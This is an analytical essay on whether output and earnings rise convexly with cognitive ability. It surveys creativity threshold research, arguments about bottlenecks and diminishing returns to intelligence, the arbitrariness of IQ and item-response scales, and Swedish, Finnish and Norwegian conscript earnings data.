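Defenders of ability tests agree that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of job performance. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, re-analysed studies in which examiners watched people do the tasks of their job. Ability test scores correlated 0.49 with performance on these hands-on tests, but only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. They also cite a study of 14,892 people in which reasoning test scores correlated 0.27 with handgun accuracy, slightly above the latest estimates for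 overall job performance. They think it implausible that reasoning matters more for shooting at a stationary target than for a whole job, and conclude that the ratings miss much of what able workers do.

Sackett and colleagues reply that people usually try their hardest while an examiner is watching, whereas performance over months also depends on effort. Output over a career is more like performance over months, so 0.49 may be too high for it. Hands-on tests also have a ceiling. In one military project, an observer with a checklist recorded whether soldiers took each necessary step in jobs such as repairing a radio. A soldier who completed every step got full marks, and one who could have repaired three radios in the same time got no more. Such tests are better than ratings for finding out whether ability matters, but not much better for finding out whether output curves upward at the top.

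## The view that returns to ability flatten out

Some writers believe that real work, like hands-on tests, has a ceiling, and that above a certain level extra ability adds little or nothing to what a person achieves. Supporters often cite a plateau in Swedish earnings data, but the idea appeared much earlier in research on creativity, where the supposed limit is an IQ of about 120.

### The creativity threshold

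Psychologists usually credit this "threshold hypothesis" to J. P. Guilford, who described a high IQ as almost necessary for creative thinking but not sufficient. His claim would produce a triangle on a graph of creativity against IQ, because people with low IQs would all be uncreative, while people with high IQs would range from uncreative to very creative. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) explains that later researchers turned this into a different claim, that creativity rises with IQ up to a threshold and then rises more slowly or not at all. Guilford himself came to reject the threshold. In one set of 25 graphs, he and a colleague found 20 triangles but no point at which average creativity stopped rising.

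A triangular scatterplot of creativity against IQ is compatible with average creativity rising in a straight line. Suppose each person's IQ sets a ceiling on their creativity, the ceiling rises in a straight line with IQ, and people are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and their ceiling. Average creativity is then half the ceiling, so it also rises in a straight line. In *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016) found support for Guilford's original claim in eight studies with a total of 12,255 people. That support is not evidence of flattening, and they called the evidence for a threshold mixed.

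Most studies measure creativity with tests of "divergent thinking", which ask people to list as many uses as they can for something like a newspaper. The oldest way to look for a threshold is to split the participants at an IQ of 120 and calculate the correlation between IQ and creativity in each group. This method is biased towards finding a threshold, because IQ scores vary less above 120 than below it, which by itself weakens the correlation. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, combined 112 studies and found an average correlation of 0.25. If scores follow a bell curve and the relationship is a straight line, an overall correlation of that size implies correlations of about 0.21 below an IQ of 120 and 0.10 above it.

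Segmented regression avoids this problem by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and searching for the breakpoint that fits best. Its results have been inconsistent. According to Weiss and colleagues, a study of 297 adults by Jauk and co-workers found breakpoints at IQs of 85, 100 and 120, depending on how the researchers scored people's ideas, but none when they asked about actual creative achievements.

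Unmotivated participants could produce a false breakpoint in the relation between IQ and creativity. Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin (2019), in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, simulated 400 people whose IQ and creativity were unrelated. They then multiplied both scores by a number between 0 and 1 that varied from person to person, to represent the effect of illness, confusion or lack of effort. The people most affected ended up with low scores on both tests, which created a correlation of 0.32 below an IQ of 120. Above 120 there was no significant correlation.

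Larger studies offer little support for a threshold at 120. Gerwig and colleagues report that an earlier meta-analysis, by Kim, found correlations of 0.235 below 120 and 0.201 above it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did not repeat the comparison, because a study whose participants average 125 will still include many people below 120. Weiss and colleagues found no breakpoint in two samples of about 450 people, but fewer than 50 people in each were above the usual threshold, too few to detect a slight flattening.

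Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, had far more high scorers. They tested 9,358 students in a Hong Kong enrichment programme, whose average IQ was about 120, and found no significant break at that point. The best single breakpoint was an IQ of 102. An extra 15 IQ points went with about 1.6 more ideas below that breakpoint but only 0.4 more above it, on a test where the average student had 11.6 ideas.

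Chiang and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns. But the bent line beat a straight one by only about 2 points on the criterion they used to compare models, and they regard 6 to 10 points as strong evidence. Only about a tenth of the students would have scored below 102 if their scores followed a bell curve, and any students who weren't trying would be concentrated in that group. Even if the bend is real, it is near average ability, and the number of ideas still rises above it.

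Listing uses for a newspaper is also very different from producing something valuable. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, combined 30 studies and found a correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement, which was stronger for science than for the arts. A correlation of that size could come from a curve of any shape. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* notes that this meta-analysis left out gifted samples, and that studies of very high-scoring children do link early ability to later patents and publications.

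### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

The AI researcher François Chollet wrote in a 2017 essay that there was no evidence that people with an IQ of 170 are more likely to have a great impact on their field than people with an IQ of 130. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his examples of the physicist Richard Feynman, who reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and reported an IQ of 124. Chollet asked how many of the roughly 50,000 people with IQs of 170 or more would ever solve a problem even a tenth as significant as the one Watson solved.

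The comparison doesn't account for how many people there are at each level. About 700 million people have IQs in the 120s and 130s, 14,000 times as many as in Chollet's top group. Even if each person in the top group were a thousand times as likely to make a discovery like Watson's, the lower group would still make about 14 times as many such discoveries.

Chollet made a better argument in a series of posts in March 2026, which the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in Asia Times. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", whereas people imagine it as something like height, which could increase without limit. Presumably he means the ratio of what a learner works out to the information available to the learner. Increasing this ratio is like making a ball rounder, and once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further improvement hardly matters.

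The game of twenty questions shows why such a bound exists. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it by asking questions with yes-or-no answers. A perfect question splits the remaining possibilities in half, so twenty perfect questions can pick out one object from about a million. If each question instead splits them into shares of *p* and 1 − *p*, the average number of questions needed to identify one of *N* objects is about

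log₂*N* / [−*p* log₂*p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

| How each question splits the possibilities | Questions needed for a million objects |
|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 43 |
| 80 / 20 | 28 |
| 70 / 30 | 23 |
| 60 / 40 | 21 |
| 50 / 50 | 20 |

The first improvement saves 15 questions and the last saves fewer than one. No player, however brilliant, can average fewer than about twenty.

The bound makes returns flatten within the human range only if clever people are already near it. Chollet thinks that individuals have not quite reached it. Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier, at least for tasks like judgement and finding patterns in sparse data. He remarks that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics, but would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to have lunch.

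Mathematics is a difficult case for Chollet's view, because mathematicians often have all the information they need. A false conjecture is false given the axioms, and the hard part is finding a counterexample. Smith reports that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. People were evidently not close to the limit of what anyone could work out from the available information.

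Chollet could reply that the AI's advantage was speed and memory, which he counts separately from intelligence and thinks people can mostly get from external tools. But ability tests don't make that distinction. People who think quickly and can hold more in mind tend to score higher, so output could keep rising with test scores even if everyone near the top had an almost perfect conversion ratio.

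### Bottlenecks

Output could also plateau because people run short of something other than ability. *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* proposes that the benefit of intelligence depends on other traits, particularly openness to new experience. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies the same reasoning to factors outside the person. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", borrowing the economists' term for the gain from adding a little more of one input while the others stay fixed. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

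The first of the other ingredients he lists is the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and animals age at their own pace. Data may also be scarce. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Laws, habits and the limits of physics constrain people however clever they are. Some systems are also chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, a measurement ten times as precise extends a forecast by only about three days.

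A bottleneck flattens the curve less if ability can reduce the need for the scarce input. Suppose an average researcher works on one project at a time, and each takes two years of thinking and then eight years of experiments. The table shows how many projects a researcher finishes in a 40-year career, under two assumptions about what each step up in ability does.

| Steps above average | Each step halves the thinking time | Each step halves the experiments needed |
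|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 13.3 |

A researcher who only thinks faster can never finish more than five projects, because the experiments take eight years each. If the researcher instead chooses experiments better, output rises convexly at first but eventually flattens when thinking becomes the bottleneck.

Amodei expects that people will be able to use intelligence to get around many bottlenecks in the long run, for example by developing faster cell experiments to replace animal ones. He thinks returns are already high in parts of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new technique for editing genes or observing cells, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

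One reason he gives is that the same few people often make these discoveries, sometimes on small projects that nobody expected much from. Another is that many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

The delay over CRISPR is good evidence that something other than slow experiments was holding biologists back. It is weaker evidence that the constraint was ability, because more biologists of the same ability might have noticed sooner. Repeated success could reflect the money and reputation that follow a first success. Amodei also imagines "a lot more" talented researchers in his tenfold estimate, so it combines the effects of having more researchers and having more able ones.

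Smith's article quotes a more pessimistic view from Clifford Sosin, who argues that a smarter reasoner is better at filling the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new facts. That is true of reasoning by itself, but researchers also run experiments, and those who choose them well get new facts sooner than those who choose badly.

### From 90 to 99.9 percent accuracy

Prediction is a useful test of these arguments because the same improvement can look small or large depending on how it is measured. Suppose each step in ability cuts a forecaster's errors by a factor of ten, raising accuracy from 90 percent to 99 and then to 99.9. In 1,000 separate forecasts, errors fall from 100 to 10 to 1. If each error costs 1,000 euros, the first step saves 90,000 euros and the second only 9,000.

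Now suppose the forecaster is making a plan that fails if any one of its forecasts is wrong, like a chain of tasks in Kremer's model. With accuracy *p*, the number of independent forecasts that a plan can rely on and still have an even chance of success is

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

which comes to about 7 forecasts at 90 percent accuracy, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. The first step adds 62 forecasts to the plan and the second adds 624.

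The first calculation assumes that every error does the same amount of harm, so each step adds less than the one before because fewer errors are left to remove. The second assumes that one error ruins the whole plan and that the forecaster can use extra accuracy to attempt longer, more valuable plans. If no useful plan needs more than 20 forecasts, the second step again adds less than the first, because the chance of completing a 20-forecast plan rises from 12 to 82 percent and then to 98 percent.

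Competition can similarly make small differences matter. For example, two forecasters might make independent errors and bet one euro whenever they disagree. If one is 99 percent accurate and the other 90 percent, they will disagree about 108 times in 1,000 questions, and the better forecaster will win 99 of those bets, for a net gain of 90 euros. If they are instead 99.9 and 99 percent accurate, they will disagree only about 11 times, and the better one will win 10, for a net gain of 9 euros. But if the first disagreement decides the whole contest, the better forecaster wins 92 percent of the time in the first case and 91 percent in the second, so making a tenth as many errors as the rival is worth almost as much as before.

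All of this assumes that 99.9 percent accuracy is possible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes in Asia Times, think that many events, such as elections, involve so much chance that trained people already predict them about as well as anyone could. If chance makes one forecast in twenty wrong, nobody can exceed 95 percent accuracy. A plan that needs 14 correct forecasts in a row will then fail more than half the time, unless the planner can adjust it along the way.

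It is hard to tell from past performance how much of the remaining error is really chance. Smith points out that researchers spent decades looking for simple laws of human language, with little success, before AI models learned to use it fluently. He suspects that economies and turbulent air may also follow patterns too complicated for people to understand but not for a machine to use.

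## Whether the shape of the curve depends on how ability is scored

The three views differ on whether the step from an IQ of 130 to 145 adds more output than the step from 100 to 115, the same amount, or less. The comparison means little unless the two steps are the same size, and test publishers set the size of each step by convention. Strictly speaking, the question has no answer until someone chooses a scale of ability.

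### How publishers make IQ scores

To make an IQ scale, a publisher gives a new test to a sample of people, ranks them by their number of correct answers, and assigns each rank the score it would have on a bell curve. The bell shape therefore comes from the scoring method. Koerselman (2011), in *Bias from the use of mean-based methods on test scores*, notes that the distribution of such scores could take any shape, although test makers often construct it to look normal.

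The next table shows invented marks for the same four people on two tests of 60 questions.

| Rank in the population | Marks on an easier test | Marks on a harder test | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 30 | 12 | 100 |
| One in six | 45 | 20 | 115 |
| One in 44 | 54 | 32 | 130 |
| One in 740 | 58 | 50 | 145 |

The three steps are worth 15, 9 and 4 marks on the easier test, and 8, 12 and 18 on the harder one. Both tests give the same IQs because IQ depends only on rank. If these people write 8, 12, 18 and 27 papers in a decade, as on the log-linear curve in the first table, their output is steeply convex in marks on the easier test and exactly linear in marks on the harder one, at half a paper per mark. Marks are no better than IQ as a measure of ability, since they depend on which questions the publisher happened to include.

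Other tests have equally arbitrary scales. *The Measurement of Student Ability in Modern Assessment Systems* (Jacob and Rothstein, 2016) notes that the organisation that produces the SAT, the American college entrance exam, could spread its scores almost evenly over their range instead of bunching them in the middle. Scores would then resemble percentiles, and graphs of output against them would bend upward much more sharply.

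Scoring is most arbitrary at the very top. A sample of 2,000 people would include only about three with IQs above 145, so the publisher has little data on that range. When someone answers every question correctly, a standard method of estimating ability can't produce an estimate, because no question was hard enough to show that person's limit. Jacob and Rothstein report that one former Michigan state test gave such students a score 10 percent above the highest otherwise possible.

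### One group of people, three curves

Let *z* be the usual score in SDs, and suppose that output is

*Y* = exp(0.4*z*)

If output is *Y* = exp(0.4*z*), where *z* is ability in standard deviations, each additional SD multiplies output by 1.49, so the curve is convex. If the same ability is rescored as *A* = exp(0.4*z*), output equals *A* and the curve is a straight line. If it is rescored as *B* = exp(*z*), output is *B*^0.4 and the curve is concave.

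| *z* | Output | Ability as *A* | Ability as *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 7.39 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 20.09 |

Output rises by 0.29 per unit of *B* over the first step, 0.16 over the second and 0.09 over the third. Nobody's output has changed, and all three scales rank people in the same order. Rescaling ability can change the shape of any curve that keeps rising. If output is *f*(*z*), for example, using *f*(*z*) as the ability score makes the curve a straight line.

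Research on SDs is still meaningful. If everyone agrees to use the bell-curve scale, "output is convex in *z*" is either true or false. But the claim is then about how output changes with a person's rank, and it doesn't show that equal increases in underlying ability bring growing returns. The scale also has no basis beyond the range of people who can be ranked. A score nine SDs above average would correspond to about one person in nine billion billion, which is a problem for forecasters who use human SDs as a unit for AI systems.

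### Ordinal and interval scales

Stevens (1946) gave these kinds of scale their standard names in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, fixes only the order of things. Stevens put intelligence scales in this group. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, though the zero point is arbitrary. An interval scale can be changed only by multiplying every value by a positive constant and adding another constant. These changes preserve convexity, so a curve that is convex in Celsius is also convex in Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order, including changes that turn a convex curve into a concave one.

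Stevens suggested asking whether a scale would still serve its purpose if all its values were squared or cubed. Squaring every IQ would not affect who gets hired when an employer picks from the top of a ranked list, but it would change the calculated gain in output per point. Stevens did not want to forbid averages and standard deviations on ordinal scales, because they had often led to useful results.

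The choice of scale has overturned findings in education research. Studies had found that the reading gap between Black and white American children grew during the first years of school. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, rescaled the scores without changing the children's rank order. Plausible transformations reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced it in another. According to Jacob and Rothstein, the change in the gap from kindergarten to third grade ranged from zero to 0.6 SD, depending on the test and the transformation. Claims about growing returns to ability are also vulnerable, because they too compare differences in one part of a scale with differences in another.

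Jacob and Rothstein would rather limit researchers to reasonable scales than stop comparing intervals between scores altogether. Most people would accept that the gap between SAT scores of 1000 and 1500 is larger than the gap between 990 and 1000, even if it isn't 50 times as large. They recommend at least checking whether a result holds under modest changes to the scale, such as taking the logarithm or exponential of the scores.

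Steep curves are harder to dismiss as products of the scale than gentle ones, because straightening them requires stretching the scale more. If output is exp(0.4*z*), the step from 130 to 145 would have to be 2.2 times as large as the step from 100 to 115 to make the curve straight. For the wage curve that rises by 11 percent per SD, the ratio would have to be only 1.2, which is easy to believe. For an outcome that tripled with every SD, it would have to be nine.

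### Scales based on the difficulty of questions

Some psychometricians, the specialists who design and analyse tests, think that item response theory provides a scale with meaningful intervals. The theory relates a person's chance of answering a question correctly to the person's ability, *θ*, and the question's difficulty, *δ*. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

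A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73 percent for someone one unit higher in ability, 88 percent at two units and 95 percent at three. Each unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.72, for any person and any question.

Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, explains the best case for treating these units as equal, which relies on trading ability against difficulty. Suppose Ben does as well on medium questions as Ann does on easy ones, and Cara does as well on medium questions as Ben does on easy ones. The steps in ability from Ann to Ben and from Ben to Cara each make up for the same increase in difficulty, so in that sense they are equal. Test data could show this to be wrong. If Ben does as well on hard questions as Ann does on medium ones, then Cara must do as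 well on hard questions as Ben does on medium ones. If she doesn't, ability and difficulty do not trade off in the way the scale requires.

Psychometricians rarely check whether test scores form an equal-interval scale. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, accuses the field of assuming that psychological attributes are quantities and hardly noticing that this is a hypothesis. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) gives a more hopeful view, that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce an equal-interval scale but could in principle do so. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, explains that errors in people's answers make the patterns required for such a scale hard to verify in practice.

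Even if the data pass every check, a choice remains. Write *b* for e^*θ* and *d* for e^*δ*, and the Rasch model becomes

*P* = *b* / (*b* + *d*)

This version predicts exactly the same answers. But if Ann, Ben and Cara had abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale, they now have 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The data can show that the step from Ann to Ben is equivalent to the step from Ben to Cara, but not whether equivalent steps should count as equal additions or equal multiplications. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, states the general rule that any increasing transformation of ability fits the answers equally well if the description of the questions changes to match. Choi's solution is a scale from 0, for someone who can do none of the tasks in a domain, to 1, for someone who can do them all. When Choi applied it to a law school admission test,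 people with perfect scores came out at 67, 75 or 100 percent of mastery, depending on the estimation method.

Ballou describes how the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who was not concerned with output, stretched an ability scale in 1975 to remove a correlation between how difficult questions were and how sharply they separated stronger from weaker candidates. The new scale fitted the answers just as well, and Lord saw no firm basis for preferring the old one. If the old scale was in SDs, as is conventional, his formula makes the step from +1 to +2 SD about 1.4 times as large as the step from average to +1, and the step from +2 to +3 about twice as large as that first step. Suppose output is exp(0.4*θ*), where *θ* is ability on the old scale. The third step then adds 123 percent more output than the first, but only 12 percent more per unit of Lord's scale, so the curve is almost straight on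 his scale.

Ballou concludes that item response theory can produce interval scales under the right conditions, but that it is difficult to confirm those conditions hold. Even on such a scale, equal steps in ability would offset equal increases in the difficulty of test questions, but not necessarily in the difficulty of research problems.

### Anchoring

Test scores lack meaningful intervals, so economists often try to set the scale using information from outside the test. *The Econometrics of Early Childhood Human Capital and Investments* (Cunha, Nielsen and Williams, 2021) reviews their approaches. In one of these, anchoring, researchers replace each score with the average later outcome of people who got that score, choosing an outcome that has natural units. Suppose people with IQs of 100, 115 and 130 go on to earn an average of 30,000, 36,000 and 48,000 euros a year. Those amounts become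 their anchored scores, and the step from 115 to 130 is now twice as large as the step from 100 to 115. *Secular rise in economically valuable personality traits* (Jokela, Pekkarinen and colleagues, 2017) anchors Finnish conscripts' scores to earnings, while *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (Bond and Lang, 2018) uses years of education. Jacob and Rothstein report that on Bond and Lang's scale, the Black–White reading gap stayed roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade, at about 0.7 years of education.

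A score anchored on earnings cannot provide independent evidence that earnings rise convexly with ability. In the example, people with anchored scores of 30,000, 36,000 and 48,000 have average earnings of 30,000, 36,000 and 48,000. Anchoring makes the graph of earnings against scores a straight line, whatever the original curve looked like. Using a second group of people for the graph doesn't solve the problem. A bend would then show that the relationship between scores and earnings differs between the two groups, but it wouldn't show whether either relationship is convex.

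Anchoring also moves the arbitrary choice of scale from the test to the outcome. Jacob and Rothstein warn that a scale based on education need not match one based on earnings, and that moving a student from nine to ten years of education may take more effort than moving one from 15 to 16. Later events can change the scale too. An effective programme for struggling teenagers would raise the average education of people who had scored badly in kindergarten. This would narrow the gaps at the bottom of the kindergarten scale, even though the children's test answers had not changed.

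A further difficulty is that students' rankings depend on how test questions are weighted. In *The Anatomy of a High-Return Question*, Moreno-Medina, Nielsen and Rodriguez (2026) linked more than 3,500 questions from Texas school tests to the students' adult earnings. Among students who were in eighth grade in 1996, those who answered a given question correctly earned more at 25 than those who got it wrong, by roughly 10 percent to over 50 percent depending on the question. When Moreno-Medina and colleagues weighted questions by how well they predicted earnings, many students' rankings changed. Even among students in the same twentieth of the ordinary score distribution, the new scores often spread over more than two SDs.

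Rescaling ability from *z* to exp(*z*) changes the gaps between people but does not change their order. Weighting the questions differently can change the order too, so different people may be at the high-ability end of a curve of output against ability.

### Chess ratings

Chess has a scale whose intervals mean something without reference to any population. If one player's Elo rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

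*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

In the Elo model, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 percent, 200 points means 76 percent and 400 points means 91 percent, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. The formula is the Rasch model with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty.

A post by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, shows the ratings of chess programs rising in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about a millionfold in 30 years. On this evidence, each doubling, together with the accompanying improvement in algorithms, added about the same number of rating points, so returns to these inputs diminished steeply.

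The straight line still depends on a choice of scale. We could define a player's strength as *S* = 10^(rating/400). A player with strength *S*₁ then has an expected score of *S*₁/(*S*₁ + *S*₂) against one with strength *S*₂. On this scale, a gain of 400 points is a tenfold gain in strength, and chess programs improved exponentially. Both scales predict the same results. A 100-point gap corresponds to a fixed expected score, but that doesn't determine whether a 100-point gain should count as adding a fixed amount of strength or multiplying strength by a fixed factor.

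The post uses chess to question the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. If a machine's intelligence grew at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, it would grow barely faster than linearly. If a forecaster measured intelligence on a different scale and rewrote the equation to match, the machine would still reach each level on the same date. It is hard to know which equation is correct. The post leaves open whether designing machines has diminishing returns, as chess does, though its author finds this very plausible.

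### What relabelling cannot change

Rescaling ability scores without changing people's order does not change how much the person at each rank produces. In the exp(0.4*z*) example, a person who ranks one in 740 produces 1.49 times as much as one who ranks one in 44, and 2.2 times as much as one who ranks one in six. A laboratory deciding whether to pay the one-in-740 person twice as much as the one-in-six person needs the 2.2 ratio, but it does not need to know whether equal differences in score are equal differences in ability. It does need to know which population the ranks refer to, because one in 740 physicists is a much more select rank than one in 740 adults.

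Rescaling ability scores can't remove a complete plateau either. If people at the 99th percentile produce no more than people at the 90th, that remains true on any scale. But rescaling can remove diminishing returns. For example, the bend in the Hong Kong students' results would disappear if each IQ point above 102 counted for a quarter as much as each point below it.

Comparing two outcomes directly removes the need for an ability scale. Suppose a person with ability score *z* earns exp(0.4*z*) times as much as the average person and produces exp(0.8*z*) times as many patents. Relative patents then equal the square of relative earnings, so a group that earns twice as much as another produces four times as many patents. This relationship is convex however ability is scored. If scores are anchored on earnings, a graph of patents against them shows how much faster patents rise than pay.

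Another approach is to compare each gain with the training or computing it requires. Suppose 500 hours of training would move a person from the middle rank to one in six, and another 2,000 hours would be needed to reach one in 44. In the example, output would rise by 0.49 and then by 0.73. The second step adds more output, but the gain per 1,000 hours falls from 0.98 to 0.37. Hours and output both have natural units, so this result holds however we label the ranks. The same comparison works for the chess evidence. Programs needed roughly as many doublings of computing power to go from an even score against a fixed opponent to 64 percent as they did to go from 64 to 76 percent. The second improvement therefore took far more extra computing than the first, and this result doesn't depend on a rating scale.

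## Whether earnings rise faster at the top of the ability range

Pay is measured in natural units. The Nordic armed forces tested their conscripts, so researchers there can link pay to ability scores for most of a generation of men. Researchers who have used these records still disagree about how pay changes with ability at the top of the range.

### The Swedish plateau

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,387 Swedish-born men whom the army had tested at 18 or 19 on verbal understanding, technical comprehension, spatial ability and logic, and scored overall from 1 to 9. They averaged each man's wages from age 35 to 45, sorted the men by wage, and calculated average ability at each wage level.

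Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about 60,000 euros a year. Above that it levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them. Ability also levelled off among the most prestigious occupations, though less sharply. For example, differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their ability (Linköping University, 2023).

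Keuschnigg and colleagues had predicted a plateau, partly from a model by Denrell and Liu, which Oikofuge explains in *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*. Each simulated person has a level of skill, but every success also makes the next one more likely. Highly skilled people succeed often but are rare. Moderately skilled people are much more common, and enough of them get lucky early to outnumber the highly skilled in the most successful group. That group can then have a lower average skill than the group below it.

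Large amounts of luck don't always produce a plateau in ability. If the logarithm of earnings were the sum of ability and luck, and both followed bell curves, average ability would rise in a straight line with log earnings, however much luck mattered. For ability to level off, extreme luck must be more common than in a bell curve, or early luck must compound, as it does in the model. Low (2023), in *You're right*, quotes the Swedish researchers' conclusion that family resources or luck probably explain extreme success better than ability does.

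### Ability at a given income and income at a given ability

The Swedish curve shows the average ability of men at each income, but convexity concerns their average income at each level of ability. The first curve can level off even if the second bends upward.

Suppose ability affects a man's chance of getting a well-paid job, but whether that job pays 60,000 or 120,000 euros depends only on luck. The table gives invented numbers for 1,040 men.

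| Ability score | Men | Earning €30,000 | Earning €60,000 | Earning €120,000 | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 800 | 760 | 30 | 10 | €32,250 |
| +1 SD | 200 | 160 | 30 | 10 | €39,000 |
| +2 SD | 40 | 16 | 18 | 6 | €57,000 |
| Average score of the group | | +0.2 SD | +0.85 SD | +0.85 SD | |

The bottom row shows a plateau like the Swedish one, since men earning 120,000 euros score no higher than men earning 60,000 euros. Yet average income rises convexly with ability, by 6,750 euros over the first step in ability and 18,000 euros over the second.

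In the blog post *IQ & Income*, Persistent Ruminator recognises that these are different curves but still thinks the plateau suggests diminishing returns, because top earners should average well above 115 if scores above 115 brought a large gain in income. The table is a counterexample. Men at +2 SD are three times as likely as men at +1 SD to earn at least 60,000 euros, but the average score in the well-paid jobs is still below +1 SD because only 24 of the 104 men in them are at +2 SD.

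If pay plateaus, so that ability makes no difference within the well-paid group, men at any score can't average more than that group does, which is 75,000 euros in the example. The income curve must therefore flatten once nearly everyone at a given score has a well-paid job. In the table, men at +2 SD are still well short of that point, because 40 percent of them earn only 30,000 euros.

### Finland and Norway

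In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the Swedish analysis with Finnish men born between 1962 and 1974. About 415,000 of them were in the earnings register, and 347,000 of those also had test results. Earnings were wages plus income from their own businesses, adjusted for inflation and averaged over ages 35 to 45, as in Sweden. The cognitive test had 40 questions each on visual patterns, words and arithmetic. Terviö weighted the three parts by how well they predicted earnings, which is a form of anchoring. Using the army's nine-point score instead produced a curve of almost the same shape.

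Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar. In the top tenth, the Finnish curve keeps rising and becomes steeper. Finnish men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average ability score at about the 60th percentile. At the 90th percentile of earnings the average was at the 68th, and in the top 1 percent it was at the 80th. The army designed its highest score category to hold about 4 percent of men, but 29 percent of the top earners were in it. In Sweden, the share in the highest category was flat from the 90th to the 97th earnings percentile and fell steeply above that.

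*Steeper at the Top*, by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö, is the published successor to this note and the study of Finland and Norway that Marginal Revolution discussed. It covers over 350,000 men in each country, and the results are very similar in both. The top 1 percent of earners scored on average 1 SD higher than median earners, who scored about 0.5 SD higher than the bottom 1 percent. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any men with the lowest scores were among the top earners.

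Each year the Finnish register replaces every wage in the top 1 percent with the median of that 1 percent, a practice known as top-coding. This affects almost 90 percent of the yearly wages of men in the top earnings percentile. Top-coding mixes up the order of men near the top, which probably makes the relationship between ability and earnings there look weaker than it is. It therefore can't easily explain why the Finnish curve is steeper than the Swedish one.

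Some of the steepness comes from plotting earnings in percentiles, because each percentile covers more of an SD near the top than in the middle. If ability scores and log earnings both followed bell curves and were linearly related with a correlation of 0.43, the average ability percentiles at the 80th and 90th percentiles of earnings and in the top 1 percent would be 61, 66 and 80. Terviö found very similar values of 60, 68 and 80. The upper part of the Finnish curve is therefore about what a log-linear relationship would produce. Under such a relationship, earnings in euros rise convexly with ability, but percentage gains don't have to increase at the top.

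The lower part fits less well, because average ability hardly changes below the 40th percentile of earnings. Terviö suspects that errors explain at least the dip in ability at the very bottom. For example, a man who moved abroad without telling the authorities would appear to earn almost nothing, whatever his ability. Test results are also missing for 31 percent of the men in the bottom tenth of earners, compared with about 15 percent of those above the 30th percentile.

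Terviö also plotted average earnings at each level of ability, which bears directly on convexity. Men's average earnings percentile rose almost in a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, and faster at both ends. A graph of percentiles would look much the same if ability and earnings both followed bell curves and were linearly related. With earnings in euros, the steepening at the top was more visible, as it would be on a log-linear curve.

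Top-coding hides how much the highest earners made but not who they were, so it doesn't affect one of the Finnish figures. Men in the top 1 percent of ability scores had wages in the national top 1 percent in 11 percent of the years between ages 35 and 45. That is a little less than eleven times the average rate for men in the study, because the national comparison includes women and workers of all ages, which makes the top 1 percent easier for a middle-aged man to enter.

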